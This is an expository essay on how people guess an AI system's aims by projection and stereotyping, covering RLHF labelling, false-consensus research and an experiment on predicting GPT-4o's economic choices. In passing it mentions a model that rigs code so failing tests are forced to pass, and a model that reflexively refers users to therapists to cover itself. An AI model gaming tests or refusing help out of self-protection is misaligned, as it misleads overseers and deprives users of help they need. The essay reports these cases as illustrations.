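# How people infer an AI system's preferences: projection and stereotyping

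## What it means to guess what an AI system wants

People who train, use or check an AI system often have to guess its aims, because its output rarely makes them clear. Psychologists study how people make the same kind of guess about each other, and they have names for two common shortcuts. Projection is guessing from what one would want oneself, while stereotyping is guessing from an image of the group the other belongs to.

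Suppose a woman is paid to compare a chatbot's answers. A user has written that their relationship ended three weeks ago and they are sleeping badly, and asks how to get through the working week. One answer offers two kind sentences and suggests seeing a therapist. The other gives a page of practical advice. While she decides which is better, she will probably form some idea of what the short answer was for. Its text fits several explanations. The assistant could have been protecting a person who might be in worse shape than the message suggests, following a rule to recommend professional help whenever feelings come up, or avoiding blame for itself or the company that made it.

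The case is invented, but developers worry about similar ones. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of the character it wants its Claude models to have, uses almost the same rule as a warning. It warns that a model trained to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even where that did the person no good, might come to see itself as something that "cares more about covering myself than meeting the needs of the person". It also treats too much caution as a risk just as real as harm or dishonesty.

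The rater could check her guess, because the possible motives lead to different behaviour later. If the next user mentions that he already has a therapist, an assistant that cares about him would give him practical advice, while one following a rule triggered by the topic would recommend a therapist again. An assistant trying to avoid blame might tell him to ask his therapist.

### How a rating changes a system

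The rater's choice matters because of a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts with a language model, a system that generates text by predicting which words come next. The model produces two or more answers to one prompt, and a person marks the better one. If several people label the same pair, the developers combine their labels, for instance by majority vote. A second model, the reward model, learns from these labels to score any answer. In the usual version, the gap between two answers' scores determines the predicted chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring one. A one-point gap means a chance of e/(1 + e), or about 73%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes these four steps and notes that some related methods skip the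 reward model and train on the labels directly. Either way, if raters keep choosing the short answer, the assistant will send more people to therapists, including people whose messages no rater saw.

The standard formal description of feedback has no separate term for the rater's guess about motives. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) represents feedback as y = f(H, x, ε), where H is the human, x is the set of outputs shown and ε is random noise. The paper assumes that the human's desires are consistent with some reward function, and acknowledges that the framework simplifies reality in several ways. If the rater marks the short answer down because she takes it for corporate self-protection, the reward model can only learn that the answer was worse.

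RLHF is no longer the only way developers shape a model after its first training. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one part of a process that also includes training on example instructions and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A statistical survey with the same main title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), covers a variant in which a capable language model supplies the comparisons instead of people, at lower cost but with its own biases. According to Lambert, RLHF is still the dominant method for fitting style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. These are also the areas that leave the most room for guesses about motive. People can see that a model got a sum wrong without a theory of its motives, but judging whether an answer is suitably careful or merely evasive can depend on one.

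### Four things that are easy to confuse

The rater has her own preferences. She may like blunt, practical help and dislike being sent elsewhere. The assistant has its actual dispositions, meaning what it would do across many messages like this one. The rater also has a belief about the assistant's goals, say that it wants to protect people, and a belief about its abilities, perhaps that it cannot tell ordinary heartbreak from real danger. Any of these four can change while the others stay the same.

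A preference label alone does not show whether it reflects the rater's taste, her belief about the assistant's goals, or her belief about its abilities. If she gives a low mark to a short answer, she might have welcomed the same two sentences from a friend but disliked them here because she thought the assistant was covering itself. If she gives a high mark to a short answer with no practical advice, she may still want such advice, but not from a system she expects to get it wrong. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) models how beliefs about a system's abilities affect preference labels. The easiest mistake is to treat the rater's belief about the assistant's goals as a description of the assistant. However confident she is, that belief is evidence about her until someone compares it with what the assistant does.

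Research on stereotypes makes a distinction roughly like the one between goals and abilities. In *Mind Perception*, a review of how people infer each other's thoughts and wishes, Ames and Mason report that stereotypes of social groups vary mainly along two dimensions, warmth and competence. They argue that calling someone warm or cold amounts to reading that person's mind, because it carries assumptions about goals and intentions, but they doubt that calling someone competent does.

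Even the first item on the list, the rater's own preferences, can be hard to identify from her labels, since her employer may not be asking for them. Coyne separates three roles that a rater can play. She can extend the designers' judgments to new cases, supply evidence about some fact (including what the public thinks), or exercise some authority of her own as a representative of the population. The wording of the task influences which role she takes. "Which best fits company policy?" leads her to guess what the designers want, while a question about what most people would find offensive leads her to guess what the public thinks. If she is simply asked whether an output is offensive, she could be playing any of the three roles. A rater can therefore be guessing about the designers, the public and the assistant within a single comparison, and a developer who reads the label as her personal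 taste may be wrong even apart from any guess she makes about the assistant's motives.

### In what sense a system has preferences

A statement about what an AI system wants can be about its choices, without making any claim about its inner life. Economists have a tradition called revealed preference, in which they infer what an actor wants from what it chooses. Casper and colleagues trace RLHF to that tradition, with human raters making the choices.

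Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, define a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, which lets them leave aside whether AI systems are conscious or feel pleasure. They offered 20 models from ten providers pairs of tasks or questions, and each model then had to start on the one it picked. The models' preference for shorter versions of a job was usually stronger for tedious jobs, such as alphabetical sorting, than for creative ones. They preferred explaining concepts to giving relationship advice, but also favoured questions written in a distressed tone. They strongly avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, an effect of 310 points on a scale where a 600-point gap means one option is chosen about 97% of the time.

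A heartbroken person's message asks for relationship advice in a distressed tone, which combines one feature these models tended to avoid with another they tended to prefer. A rater seems unlikely to guess these opposing preferences from her own feelings or her idea of robots.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gives a useful minimum standard for treating a model's choice as a preference, which is that the choice must stay the same when the experimenter relabels or reorders the options. If it flips, the model is responding to how the question is presented. The tests covered 30 models choosing between short-term and long-term options. Most models chose consistently under new labels at many time horizons, but for horizons of one to five years several model families did very badly when the order changed. Wang and colleagues also found that several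 of their models strongly favoured options in one position, so they randomised the order, then estimated the bias and removed it from the scores.

Researchers disagree about how consistent a preference must be across settings to count as one. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) sorts earlier research into work that treats a model as a coherent entity with stable values and work that challenges this by varying the test. When researchers gave models questionnaires designed for people, the results shifted with the language of the prompt, the order of the questions and the answer options. In the time-horizon tests, some models' results moved by more than 20 percentage points when the scenario changed and others barely moved, which suggests that neither position fits all models.

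A workable definition has to be modest. A system's preference is a pattern of choice that stays the same under rewording and reordering, within a stated range of situations. The rater may not have considered that the assistant had no preference between the answers. If it would have written the long answer had the same message begun with a different greeting, then it had no such preference, and every guess about its motive is wrong.

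### Three ways of guessing, applied to the short answer

In self-projection, the rater bases her guess on her own preferences. She would send a heartbroken stranger to a therapist out of worry, so she concludes that the assistant was protecting the user. A colleague who would have written those two sentences to avoid complaints will conclude that the assistant wanted to avoid them too.

In anthropomorphic projection, a rater infers what the assistant wants from how she thinks people in general behave, whatever her own inclinations. She may be a worrier herself and still believe that most people who answer strangers on a company's behalf look after themselves first. If she expects the assistant to be like most people, she concludes that it was avoiding blame. This is much narrower than what "anthropomorphism" often means, which is any habit of seeing human qualities in nonhuman things.

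When the rater stereotypes, she starts from a general picture of AI systems. She sees them as machines that carry out instructions, so she infers that the system gave the short answer because it was following a rule. A stereotype in this sense need not be hostile or mistaken.

The two kinds of projection come from *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025), an economics experiment on how people predict an AI system's choices. The paper defines both as overestimating how closely the system's choices match either human preferences in general or one's own preferences. The terms are more useful if they describe only what a guess is based on, so that a rater who assumes the assistant shares her motives is projecting even if she turns out to be right.

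In this example, the motive that projection or stereotyping leads to depends on the person guessing. A rater who associates AI mostly with nervous companies and their lawyers could arrive at "avoiding blame" by stereotyping, while the colleague with the tidy desk arrived at it by projection. Asking raters what they think the assistant wanted will not, by itself, reveal how they reached their answer.

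### When behaviour is clear, and when it is not

People often don't need a shortcut to infer what someone wants. Ames and Mason describe a large body of research in which people infer goals directly from others' actions and situations. Children show signs of interpreting the intentions behind actions by the age of two. In one experiment, Trope showed people photographs of ambiguous faces and varied the story that went with them. People read the same look on a coach's face as happiness when the team was winning and as anger when it was losing.

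Some AI behaviour is just as easy to interpret. Askell and colleagues mention a user who asks a model to edit code so that its tests stop failing, and the model writes code that detects those tests and forces them to pass. Anyone who reads that code can see what it was for, without relying on their own tastes or a theory about machines. But when people read intentions directly from actions, they typically assume too quickly that an action reflects a settled intention and give too little weight to circumstances.

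People can project or stereotype when a behaviour could mean several things. Ames and Mason recount an experiment by Sagar and Schofield in which schoolchildren judged ambiguous acts, such as one boy bumping into another in a hallway. Both black and white children rated the act as meaner and more threatening when the boy who did the bumping was black. The act was the same, so the difference in ratings came from the boy's race. The therapist answer is ambiguous in the same way, so a rater may interpret it using what she already believes about machines, people or herself.

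Ames and Mason deliberately limit their review to how people read other people. Experiments are needed to find out whether their account also applies to AI systems. People may mix projection and stereotyping in an unusual way when they read a chatbot, since it writes much as a person does but they know it is a machine.

Three views about how people guess an AI system's preferences need testing. The first is that people read their own preferences into the system, in which case raters' disagreements about the short answer should follow their own tastes. The second is that people treat the system as they would an ordinary person. Their guesses should then cluster around what people usually do, and learning that a human wrote the answer should make little difference. The third is that people rely on an image of what machines are like, in which case learning that a human wrote the answer should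 make a large difference. These views can all be true at once. He et al., for instance, give each of two kinds of projection its own parameter, so one person can show both.

The fourth view holds that people project onto a target that feels similar to them and stereotype one that feels different, as Ames proposed for human targets in 2004. This is uncertain even for human targets, since Ishii and Takezawa, in *Strategies for the inference of mental states*, report replications in which people projected regardless of how similar the target seemed. The proposal also concerns perceived similarity, which in Ames's studies was at most weakly related to actual similarity. If a chatbot shares a rater's taste in jokes, she might therefore assume that it shares her motives too.

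## How projection and stereotyping are measured, and when a guess from oneself is reasonable

Researchers can't tell from a single guess whether a person started from their own preferences or from a stereotype, so they look for patterns across many responses. One design collects many ratings from one person, and the other collects many people's predictions of a single choice. Both use regression, which finds the straight-line formula that best predicts one set of numbers from others.

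### Many ratings from one person

In the within-person design, a rater scores several possible aims three times: how much each matters to her, how much it matters to a typical AI system, and how much it matters to the assistant in front of her. (For human targets, the kind Ames studied, a social group takes the place of AI systems.) The researcher rescales each set of scores to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and then fits this formula for that rater alone:

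assistant = (projection weight × self) + (stereotyping weight × typical system) + error

Here is an invented example, with scores from 1 to 7.

| Aim | Herself | Typical AI system | This assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving correct information | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Comforting the user | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Following a rule | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Being liked | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The projection weight is 0.82 and the stereotyping weight is 0.41, so she relies on both her own scores and her scores for a typical system, but more on her own. If two aims differ by one standard deviation in her own scores and not at all in her scores for a typical system, her predicted scores for the assistant differ by 0.82 standard deviations. A real study would need many more than four aims.

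The example works neatly because her own scores and her picture of AI systems are unrelated. Suppose another rater gives herself and the assistant the same scores as the first rater did, but thinks of AI systems as rather like herself and scores them 6, 5, 2 and 3. Her projection weight is −0.41 and her stereotyping weight is 1.29. If she raises the assistant's score for comforting the user by one point, to 5, the weights become 0.38 and 0.61. Her own scores and her scores for AI systems correlate at 0.95, so the regression can barely separate their effects. If the two sets were identical, it would have no unique solution. Adding items helps a little, but it helps more to choose aims on which raters' own scores differ from their scores for AI systems.

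A high projection weight can also arise without projection, because most people give high scores to pleasant aims whether they are describing themselves or somebody else. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, faced this problem when they asked students to estimate how many people would agree with each of 40 statements from a personality test. They also had the students rate how desirable it was to agree with each statement. The link between students' own answers and their estimates remained after controlling for those ratings. A study of AI raters could also control for desirability.

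A similar problem arises when a rater assumes that an AI system has the preferences of people in general. Her own scores may get a high weight only because she is fairly typical herself. To distinguish this from projection of her own preferences, the researcher has to ask her about the typical person as well as the typical system.

Rescaling also discards the overall level. If a rater thinks the assistant cares about everything half as much as she does, her projection weight is still a perfect 1. The formula does not include the assistant's actual behaviour, so the weight does not measure whether she guessed right.

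### One choice, many people

The across-person design is the one that He and colleagues used. People first make a choice for themselves, and then predict what an AI system would choose in the same problem. The researcher fits one line through everybody's answers:

prediction = α + ρ × (own choice) + error

The slope ρ is the self-projection coefficient. In another invented example, four people each divide 100 tokens between themselves and a stranger. They give away 0, 20, 40 and 60 tokens, and they predict that an assistant would give away 20, 30, 35 and 45, respectively. The best-fitting line has a slope of 0.4, so each extra token a person gives goes with a prediction 0.4 tokens higher.

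Say that the assistant actually gives 50. The slope would be 0.4 if it gave 5 instead, since ρ depends only on how predictions differ between people. The average prediction contains separate information, which He and colleagues capture with a second parameter, r. In their model a person's prediction is

ρ × (own choice) + (1 − ρ) × (average human choice) + r × (AI choice − average human choice).

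Averaged over everyone, the first two terms add up to the average human choice, whatever ρ is. In the example, people give 30 tokens on average and predict that the assistant will give 32.5, so they anticipated 2.5 of the 20 tokens that separate the assistant from them, and r is one eighth. If r were 1, their predictions would be right on average. A value near 0 indicates anthropomorphic projection.

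Neither number is a stereotyping weight. If all four people share a stereotype of machines as stingy, every prediction falls by the same amount, which lowers α but does not change the slope. The slope therefore cannot be used to detect a stereotype that everyone holds, however strong it is.

When people hold different images of AI systems, the slope can mislead in the other direction. Suppose nobody consults their own choice when predicting the assistant's. Each person's prediction rises by 0.8 tokens for every extra token they expect from AI systems in general, and that expectation is 0.5 tokens higher for every token they give away themselves. The slope is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 again, but all of it comes from the category image.

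He and colleagues did not ask participants what AI systems in general would do, so their data cannot be used to separate these cases. A researcher who collected ratings of AI systems in general could add them to the regression and see how much of the slope remained.

The part that disappeared would not necessarily be plain stereotyping. A generous person may think machines are generous only because she already projected her own generosity onto them. Testing this would take an experiment that changes people's image of AI systems but not their own preferences.

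### Other reasons for a positive slope

A correlation between people's choices and their predictions does not show which came first. Krueger and Clement point out that people might adopt a behaviour because they believe it is common. This can be sensible in games, where a player may cooperate because she expects her partner to. *Isn't everyone like me?*, a study of how players' beliefs about others resemble their own choices, therefore considers whether a belief would have justified the choice. About 13% of its participants were cooperative, and almost all of them picked the same option. Their beliefs resembled those of more self-interested players who picked it, but the study does not count them as evidence of projection, because that option made sense for a cooperative player under any belief. The direction of influence is less of a concern when people make predictions about an assistant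 that has no part in the game.

People who choose differently may also have understood the options differently. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* reports that people's choices and their estimates about others were more closely linked when a question left more room for interpretation. The link was also closer when the experimenters asked a general version of a question than when they asked a specific one. Similarly, two raters who disagree about whether an assistant wants to be "supportive" may be disagreeing because one takes the word to mean a kind tone and the other a concrete plan. Questions about token amounts leave less room for such differences in interpretation.

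Careless answers, by contrast, make the slope too small. If only four fifths of the variation in recorded choices reflects stable preferences, a true slope of 0.5 will show up as 0.4. He and colleagues corrected for this by using each person's choices in related problems, and every slope they could correct went up. They also asked participants for a prediction about a problem they had never answered for themselves, so participants could not just repeat a remembered answer.

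### The false consensus effect

Psychologists long treated predicting others from oneself as a mistake. In the best-known demonstration, Ross, Greene and House (*The "False Consensus Effect"*, 1977) asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". The 48 who agreed estimated on average that 62.2% of students would agree, while those who refused estimated 33.0%.

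The definition is relative, so people can show the effect without thinking they are in the majority. In another of the studies, students imagined that a supermarket wanted to use a film of them in an advertisement. Those who would have signed the release thought 75.6% of their peers would sign, while those who would have refused thought 57.3% would. The refusers expected most people to sign, but they still showed the effect because their estimate was lower than the signers'.

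Ross and colleagues also found that people's own choices affected what they inferred from other people's choices. Students who refused to wear the sandwich board drew stronger conclusions about the character of someone who had agreed than about someone who had refused, while students who agreed drew conclusions of about equal strength in both cases. If this carries over to AI systems, a rater who would have written the page of practical advice may draw stronger conclusions about a hidden motive from the therapist answer than a colleague who would have written that answer.

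The argument for calling this an error is that the two groups gave different estimates of the percentage of students who would agree to wear the board, and at most one estimate can be right.

### One's own choice as evidence

But people can be wrong without having reasoned badly. In a 1989 reanalysis of the 1977 data, the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that the students were right to treat their own choice as evidence, as Krueger and Clement report. Dawes (1999) later explained this in terms of correlation. The more common a behaviour is, the more likely any one person is to show it. Correlation works in both directions, so one person's behaviour, including one's own, is evidence of how common that behaviour is.

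The arithmetic is short. A woman has to decide whether to cooperate with a stranger or defect, and has no idea how many people cooperate. She treats every share p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so her estimate starts at 1/2. Then she notices that she herself would cooperate. A population with a share p of cooperators produces someone like her with probability p, so she should give each possible p a weight proportional to p. Her new estimate is the weighted average:

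∫p² dp ÷ ∫p dp = (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3

A defector weights each p by 1 − p and arrives at 1/3. A cooperator and a defector who reason perfectly from the same starting point should therefore differ by 1/3. Ross and colleagues' students gave estimates of 62.2% and 33.0%, close to the predicted 2/3 and 1/3.

A positive across-person slope, ρ, is not enough to show a bias. With cooperation coded as 1 and defection as 0, ideal reasoners who know nothing about people except their own choice would still produce a ρ of 1/3.

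For amounts such as tokens, the right slope depends on what people already know. In a standard model with normal distributions, it is τ²/(τ² + σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of individual gifts and τ is the standard deviation of a person's uncertainty about the average gift. If σ is 25 tokens, a slope of 0.4 is correct when τ is about 20 tokens. That is a lot of uncertainty, though perhaps not absurd for someone who has never seen the game.

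### The part that remains an error

The Bayesian defence implies that a person's own choice should matter less as other evidence comes in. Under the same assumptions, a person who has observed k cooperators among n people should estimate (k + 1)/(n + 2). Changing one answer moves the estimate by 1/(n + 2), which is about 33 percentage points for a sample of one and 4.5 for a sample of 20.

Krueger and Clement tested this with 222 students, who estimated how many people had agreed to wear the sandwich board. The students then imagined meeting one, then three, then 20 participants, all of whom had agreed. Before this, students who would have worn the board gave estimates 19.8 points higher than those who would not. After 20 agreeing strangers, the gap was still 14.9 points. Some students may have discounted the 20 strangers because the example seemed contrived, but that would not explain why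 they kept relying on their own choice, which is a sample of one.

The same paper also reports a result that is hard to reconcile with Dawes's defence. Another group of students estimated the share of blue chips in an urn where every mixture of red and blue was equally likely. After they imagined drawing one blue chip, the correct estimate was 67%, but three quarters stayed at 50%. In the sandwich-board task, learning that one stranger had agreed did not noticeably change the estimates either. People came close to the Bayesian answer when the single case was themselves but ignored a single chip or stranger, so they were probably not following Bayes's rule at all.

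To measure the excess, Krueger and Clement correlated each person's answers to the 40 statements with how much that person overestimated the share of people who agreed with each one. Someone who generalises from herself by the right amount should show no correlation, and a positive correlation means that she generalises too much. Krueger and Clement call this the truly false consensus effect. The correlation averaged 0.16 among 122 students. It did not shrink when the experimenters explained the bias beforehand or showed the true percentage after every estimate.

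Projection still made the students' estimates slightly more accurate. The estimates correlated only weakly with the true percentages, at 0.07 on average, and almost all of that correlation disappeared once Krueger and Clement removed the influence of the students' own answers. Assuming that others share one's tastes helps people whose tastes are common and misleads those whose tastes are unusual, but students with typical answers projected just as much as students with unusual ones.

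### Does the inference carry over to an AI system?

Dawes's argument applies only if there is a link between the person guessing and the target. Students judging other students have one because they come from the same population. With an AI system, the link has to come from something else, most obviously its training on human writing. A model that learned to predict what people write may well choose as people often do.

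That link is weaker than the one between two students. Suppose a rater thinks the assistant is equally likely to choose as a randomly picked person would or to choose in a way unrelated to people's choices. Cooperators' and defectors' predictions about the assistant should then differ by a sixth, half the gap that would be right for a human target.

Training on human text is also mainly a reason to expect the assistant to resemble people in general. The rater's own taste helps her predict the assistant's preferences only because it is evidence about people. If she already knows that 70% of people cooperate, her own choice adds almost no information. Human training data therefore supports anthropomorphic projection more than self-projection.

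Self-projection would be more reasonable if the assistant were tuned to the individual user. If an assistant has learned from months of conversation that a woman likes blunt advice, her liking for it is good evidence of what the assistant will give her. This applies only to preferences the system can pick up. He et al. extend their model to personalised systems by defining a person's "type" as only the preferences and circumstances that personalisation has missed. They expect people to project too much even then, because people also project their current tastes onto their own past and future selves. A paid rater usually has less to go on than a regular user. The therapist answer, for example, was written for a heartbroken stranger, so any tailoring would have been to him and not to the rater.

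Participants in He and colleagues' experiment all predicted one chatbot's average answer to one fixed prompt. The prompt contained nothing about the participants, so the answer was not tailored to them. The researchers treat a ρ of zero as the correct belief in this situation, and they expect self-projection wherever people with different preferences predict the same AI response, however good that response is.

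If an assistant's response is fixed, people who predict different responses cannot all be right, but they may still have reasoned well. Ross and colleagues' students were also estimating one fixed number, and Dawes could still defend them. Knowledge of the model would undercut this defence. A rater who has seen the assistant answer 20 similar messages has little reason left to consult her own taste. If her predictions still lean towards her own taste as strongly as before, she is making the error that Krueger and Clement found.

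Their error test could work for AI systems too, but it needs several choices from each rater. With only one choice, subtracting the model's answer from every rater's prediction doesn't change the slope.

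## The view that people read their own preferences into AI

People usually have little evidence about what an AI system is aiming at. On this view, they start from their own preferences when they guess, and their guess stays close to those preferences unless something changes it.

The strongest version of this view makes several testable predictions. People with different preferences should expect different things from the same system. A generous person should expect the system to be generous even in a situation she has never faced, because she projects her general preference for generosity rather than a specific answer. Experience with chatbots should do little to help people predict a system's choices, since using one to polish emails doesn't teach them what it would do with money. People should also project onto an AI system about as much as they project onto each other.

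The experiment by He and colleagues tests all of these predictions.

### The experiment

In January 2025, the researchers recruited 300 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant first made nine choices involving tokens worth a tenth of a cent each. They decided how much to bet on two gambles, how large a payment would make up for waiting an extra month, and how much to give a stranger in four versions of the dictator game, in which the stranger has no say. They also played two games against other participants.

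They then predicted what an AI chatbot had chosen in the same nine problems and in a tenth they hadn't seen. Each prediction within 10% of the chatbot's average earned them ten cents. The study took about 13 minutes, and participants earned $4.15 on average.

Most of these problems have no correct answer, so predicting the AI's response mainly means predicting what it will favour. This separates the experiment from work on ability, such as *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024), which found that people expect AI systems to struggle with whatever humans find difficult.

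The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers did not tell participants which model it was, but showed them its instructions, which described it as a "helpful assistant" acting for a busy user. GPT-4o had to answer with only a number (or a letter, in one game), without reasoning first. The researchers calculated its average choice from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers.

The researchers registered their plan, *Beliefs about Generative Artificial Intelligence in Economic Decisions* (2025), before collecting any data. The plan predicted that people's own choices would be positively related to their predictions, as the researchers later found.

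The table gives average results for seven of the nine problems. The last column gives the self-projection coefficient ρ.

| Problem | Own choice | Prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's choice | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| risk100: tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling them | 31.99 | 36.48 | 11.77 | 0.368 |
| risk200: tokens bet out of 200, with a 50% chance of getting 2.5 times as many | 91.80 | 96.84 | 123.10 | 0.442 |
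| discounting: tokens in 60 days that are as good as 150 in 30 days | 300.48 | 282.26 | 174.85 | 0.459 |
| dictator100: tokens given away out of 100 | 27.27 | 31.68 | 48.94 | 0.347 |
| dictator100x2: the same, but the stranger gets double | 28.92 | 32.61 | 64.02 | 0.493 |
| prisoner: percentage cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 57.33 | 51.17 | 10.08 | 0.149 |
| beauty: a number from 0 to 100, where the closest to two-thirds of the average wins | 50.65 | 48.57 | 24.13 | 0.401 |

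In all nine problems, people who chose higher numbers for themselves also predicted higher numbers for the AI. On the fitted line for dictator100, someone who gave away nothing would typically predict that the AI gave about 22 tokens, and someone who gave away half would predict about 40. If people expected the AI to do exactly what they had done, those predictions would be 0 and 50. Across the nine problems, people's own choices accounted for between 8% and 25% of the variation in their predictions, so most of the variation came from something else.

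The lowest slope, 0.149, means that cooperators expected the AI to cooperate about 15 percentage points more often than defectors did. This isn't obviously a mistake, because a gap of about 17 points would be reasonable under the assumptions of the earlier example, where the rater knows nothing about other people and thinks the AI has an even chance of resembling them. The slopes for token amounts are harder to judge because the researchers did not measure how unsure people were about the average choice.

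Choices in the prisoner's dilemma and the guessing game are also weaker evidence about preferences than choices in the other problems, because they depend on what a player expects from her opponents as well as on what she wants.

### How wrong the predictions were

To see whether people understood GPT-4o as a group, He and colleagues used a measure called relative prediction accuracy:

1 − |prediction − AI choice| ÷ (|prediction − AI choice| + |prediction − human choice|)

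In dictator100, the average prediction was 17.26 tokens away from GPT-4o's average choice and 4.41 from people's own average choice, which gives a score of 1 − 17.26/21.67, or 0.20. The score is 1 if the average prediction matches the AI's average, 0 if it matches the human average, and 0.5 if it is equally far from both. The nine scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so people expected the AI to be much more like them than it was.

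The researchers also use this score to estimate r, the parameter in their model for how much of the gap between humans and the AI people anticipate. That only works when the average prediction lies between the human and AI averages, and in risk100 it doesn't. On average, people bet 31.99 tokens and GPT-4o bet 11.77, but people predicted that it would bet 36.48. Because the formula uses absolute distances, the score is 0.154, as if people had anticipated some of GPT-4o's caution, when they actually expected it to bet more than they did. Keeping the signs gives an r of −0.22, which the model does not allow. Going by the published figures, the gap between people's bets and their predictions is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

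The score also depends heavily on which AI system people's predictions are compared with. The researchers gave the same problems to three other models. In dictator100, GPT-4o-mini gave away 31.39 tokens, almost exactly what people had predicted, which raises the score to 0.94. Gemini-1.5-Flash gave nothing and Gemini-1.5-Pro gave 88.86. It would therefore be rash to conclude from this experiment that people are bad at predicting AI systems in general, especially as GPT-4o is now an old model.

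The age of the model matters much less for ρ, which does not depend on what the AI chose. But the result could be out of date if people's idea of chatbots has changed since January 2025.

### Whether people were projecting a taste

The tenth problem, dictator200, was included to check whether participants were just repeating remembered answers. They predicted, on average, that the AI would give away 62.32 of 200 tokens, while GPT-4o gave 95.76.

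Their gifts in the other dictator games still predicted their answers. Someone who had given ten more tokens in dictator100 predicted about 8.5 more in dictator200. Since the second pot is twice as large, the slope is 0.42 when gifts are measured as shares of the pot. Gifts in any one of the four earlier games explained 10% to 18% of the variation in these predictions, while bets in the gambles explained at most 4%. It is also unlikely that some people just type large numbers whatever the question, because then bets should have predicted the answers about as well as gifts did.

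A participant could still have remembered giving away a fifth of the pot and applied the same fraction again. A bigger worry is that everyone chose for themselves before predicting the AI's choices, so their own preferences were fresh in their minds. The researchers shuffled the problems within each part but not the order of the parts. Raters don't usually write their own answer before comparing two others, so they may project less than these participants did. Asking half the participants to predict first would show how much the order matters.

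Other checks suggest that the slopes are, if anything, too low. He and colleagues corrected for careless answers with an instrumental-variable method, which keeps only the part of each choice that the person's choices in related problems could predict. In the six problems where they could apply it, the slopes rose from 0.35–0.49 to 0.41–0.55. The highest corrected value, for dictator100x2, is the least trustworthy, because that problem failed a statistical test of the method's assumptions. The researchers also found that 11% of participants had copied text from the page, some perhaps to ask a chatbot for help. Excluding these participants hardly changed the slopes.

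People could also predict that the AI will make the same choice as them without thinking that it shares their tastes. A participant may believe that her answer is correct and that a capable machine will find it. Many people do seem to see machines this way, since participants in the studies reported in *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026) consistently judged that AI decides by reason and humans by emotion.

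This explanation is plausible for the guessing game but less so for gifts to a stranger, where there is no correct amount. Yet the slopes for gifts were about as high as those for the guessing game. Participants also did not project noticeably more if they thought that AI makes better decisions than humans. The explanation therefore probably accounts for some of the effect, but not most of it.

### Experience with chatbots, and other people as targets

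Participants used generative AI two days a week on average. Those who used it at least that often had slopes only 0.056 lower than the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with paid subscriptions projected as much as everyone else, and people who had used a text chatbot projected slightly more than those who hadn't. None of these groups predicted GPT-4o's choices more accurately.

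This result is uncertain. The data are compatible with frequent use lowering the slope by as much as 0.16, a sizeable reduction from a typical value of about 0.4. The results also vary a lot by problem. Frequent users had a higher slope than the others in risk100 (0.51 against 0.24) but a lower one in the guessing game (0.29 against 0.52).

Ordinary use gives people little practice at predicting how a chatbot would divide money with a stranger, because few people ever see one do it. The experiment doesn't show whether people would predict better after watching the model make dozens of such choices. The students in Krueger and Clement's study kept projecting even when they saw the right answer after every estimate, which is some reason to doubt that they would.

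In September 2025, the researchers repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted the average choices of other participants instead of a chatbot's. The slope for AI targets averaged 0.87 times the slope for human targets. He and colleagues conclude that people project onto AI about as much as onto each other.

That average combines quite different results. In the two gambles, the slopes were slightly higher for the AI than for people, but the difference could be due to chance. In three of the four dictator games, the slopes for the AI were clearly lower, at 0.63 to 0.75 times those for people. After the correction for careless answers, the dictator slopes were 0.41 to 0.55 for the AI and 0.62 to 0.69 for people. Participants seem to have been less willing to assume that a machine shared their generosity than that other people did. Their own choices also explained less of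 the variation in their predictions about the AI. In dictator100, participants' own gifts explained 37% of the variation in their predictions about other people, but only 12% for the AI.

The two groups took part eight months apart and differed in average age (37 and 44), so modest differences between them may not mean much. Even so, a ratio of 0.87 seems too high if people were reasoning carefully. In the earlier example, which assumed an even chance that the AI resembles people, careful reasoning would give a ratio of 0.5.

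### What makes up the rest of the guess

In most of the problems, people's own choices had less than half the weight in their predictions. The published averages allow a rough estimate of what the remainder looked like, although He and colleagues do not make this calculation themselves. Suppose that each prediction mixes the person's own choice, with weight ρ, and some other expectation, with weight 1 − ρ. The average of that other expectation is then

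(mean prediction − ρ × mean own choice) ÷ (1 − ρ).

For dictator100, this is (31.68 − 0.347 × 27.27) ÷ 0.653, or about 34 tokens, while GPT-4o gave 49. For risk100 it is about 39 tokens, compared with GPT-4o's 12. Taking out people's own choices therefore does not leave an accurate picture of the AI. The paper reaches a similar conclusion another way. If people had been mixing their own choice with GPT-4o's real one, ρ and r would add up to 1, but in its estimates they add up to between 0.28 and 0.60.

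In four of the problems, the remainder is close to the middle of the answer scale. It is 50% for the prisoner's dilemma, 47 out of 100 for the guessing game and 101 out of 200 for risk200. In the discounting problem, where answers could range from 150 to 400, it is 267, close to the midpoint of 275. People who have no idea what an AI would do might well pick something near the middle. The researchers suggest that participants may have fallen back on a simple default because the task was hard.

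A pull towards the middle of the scale would also explain why risk100 was the only problem in which people's predictions moved away from GPT-4o's choice. People bet 32 tokens on average, so the middle was above their average, while GPT-4o's choice was below it. In the other eight problems, the middle and GPT-4o's choice were on the same side of the human average, so a pull towards the middle would also have moved predictions towards GPT-4o's choice. That movement may therefore have been a coincidence, and not a sign that people anticipated how the model differs from them.

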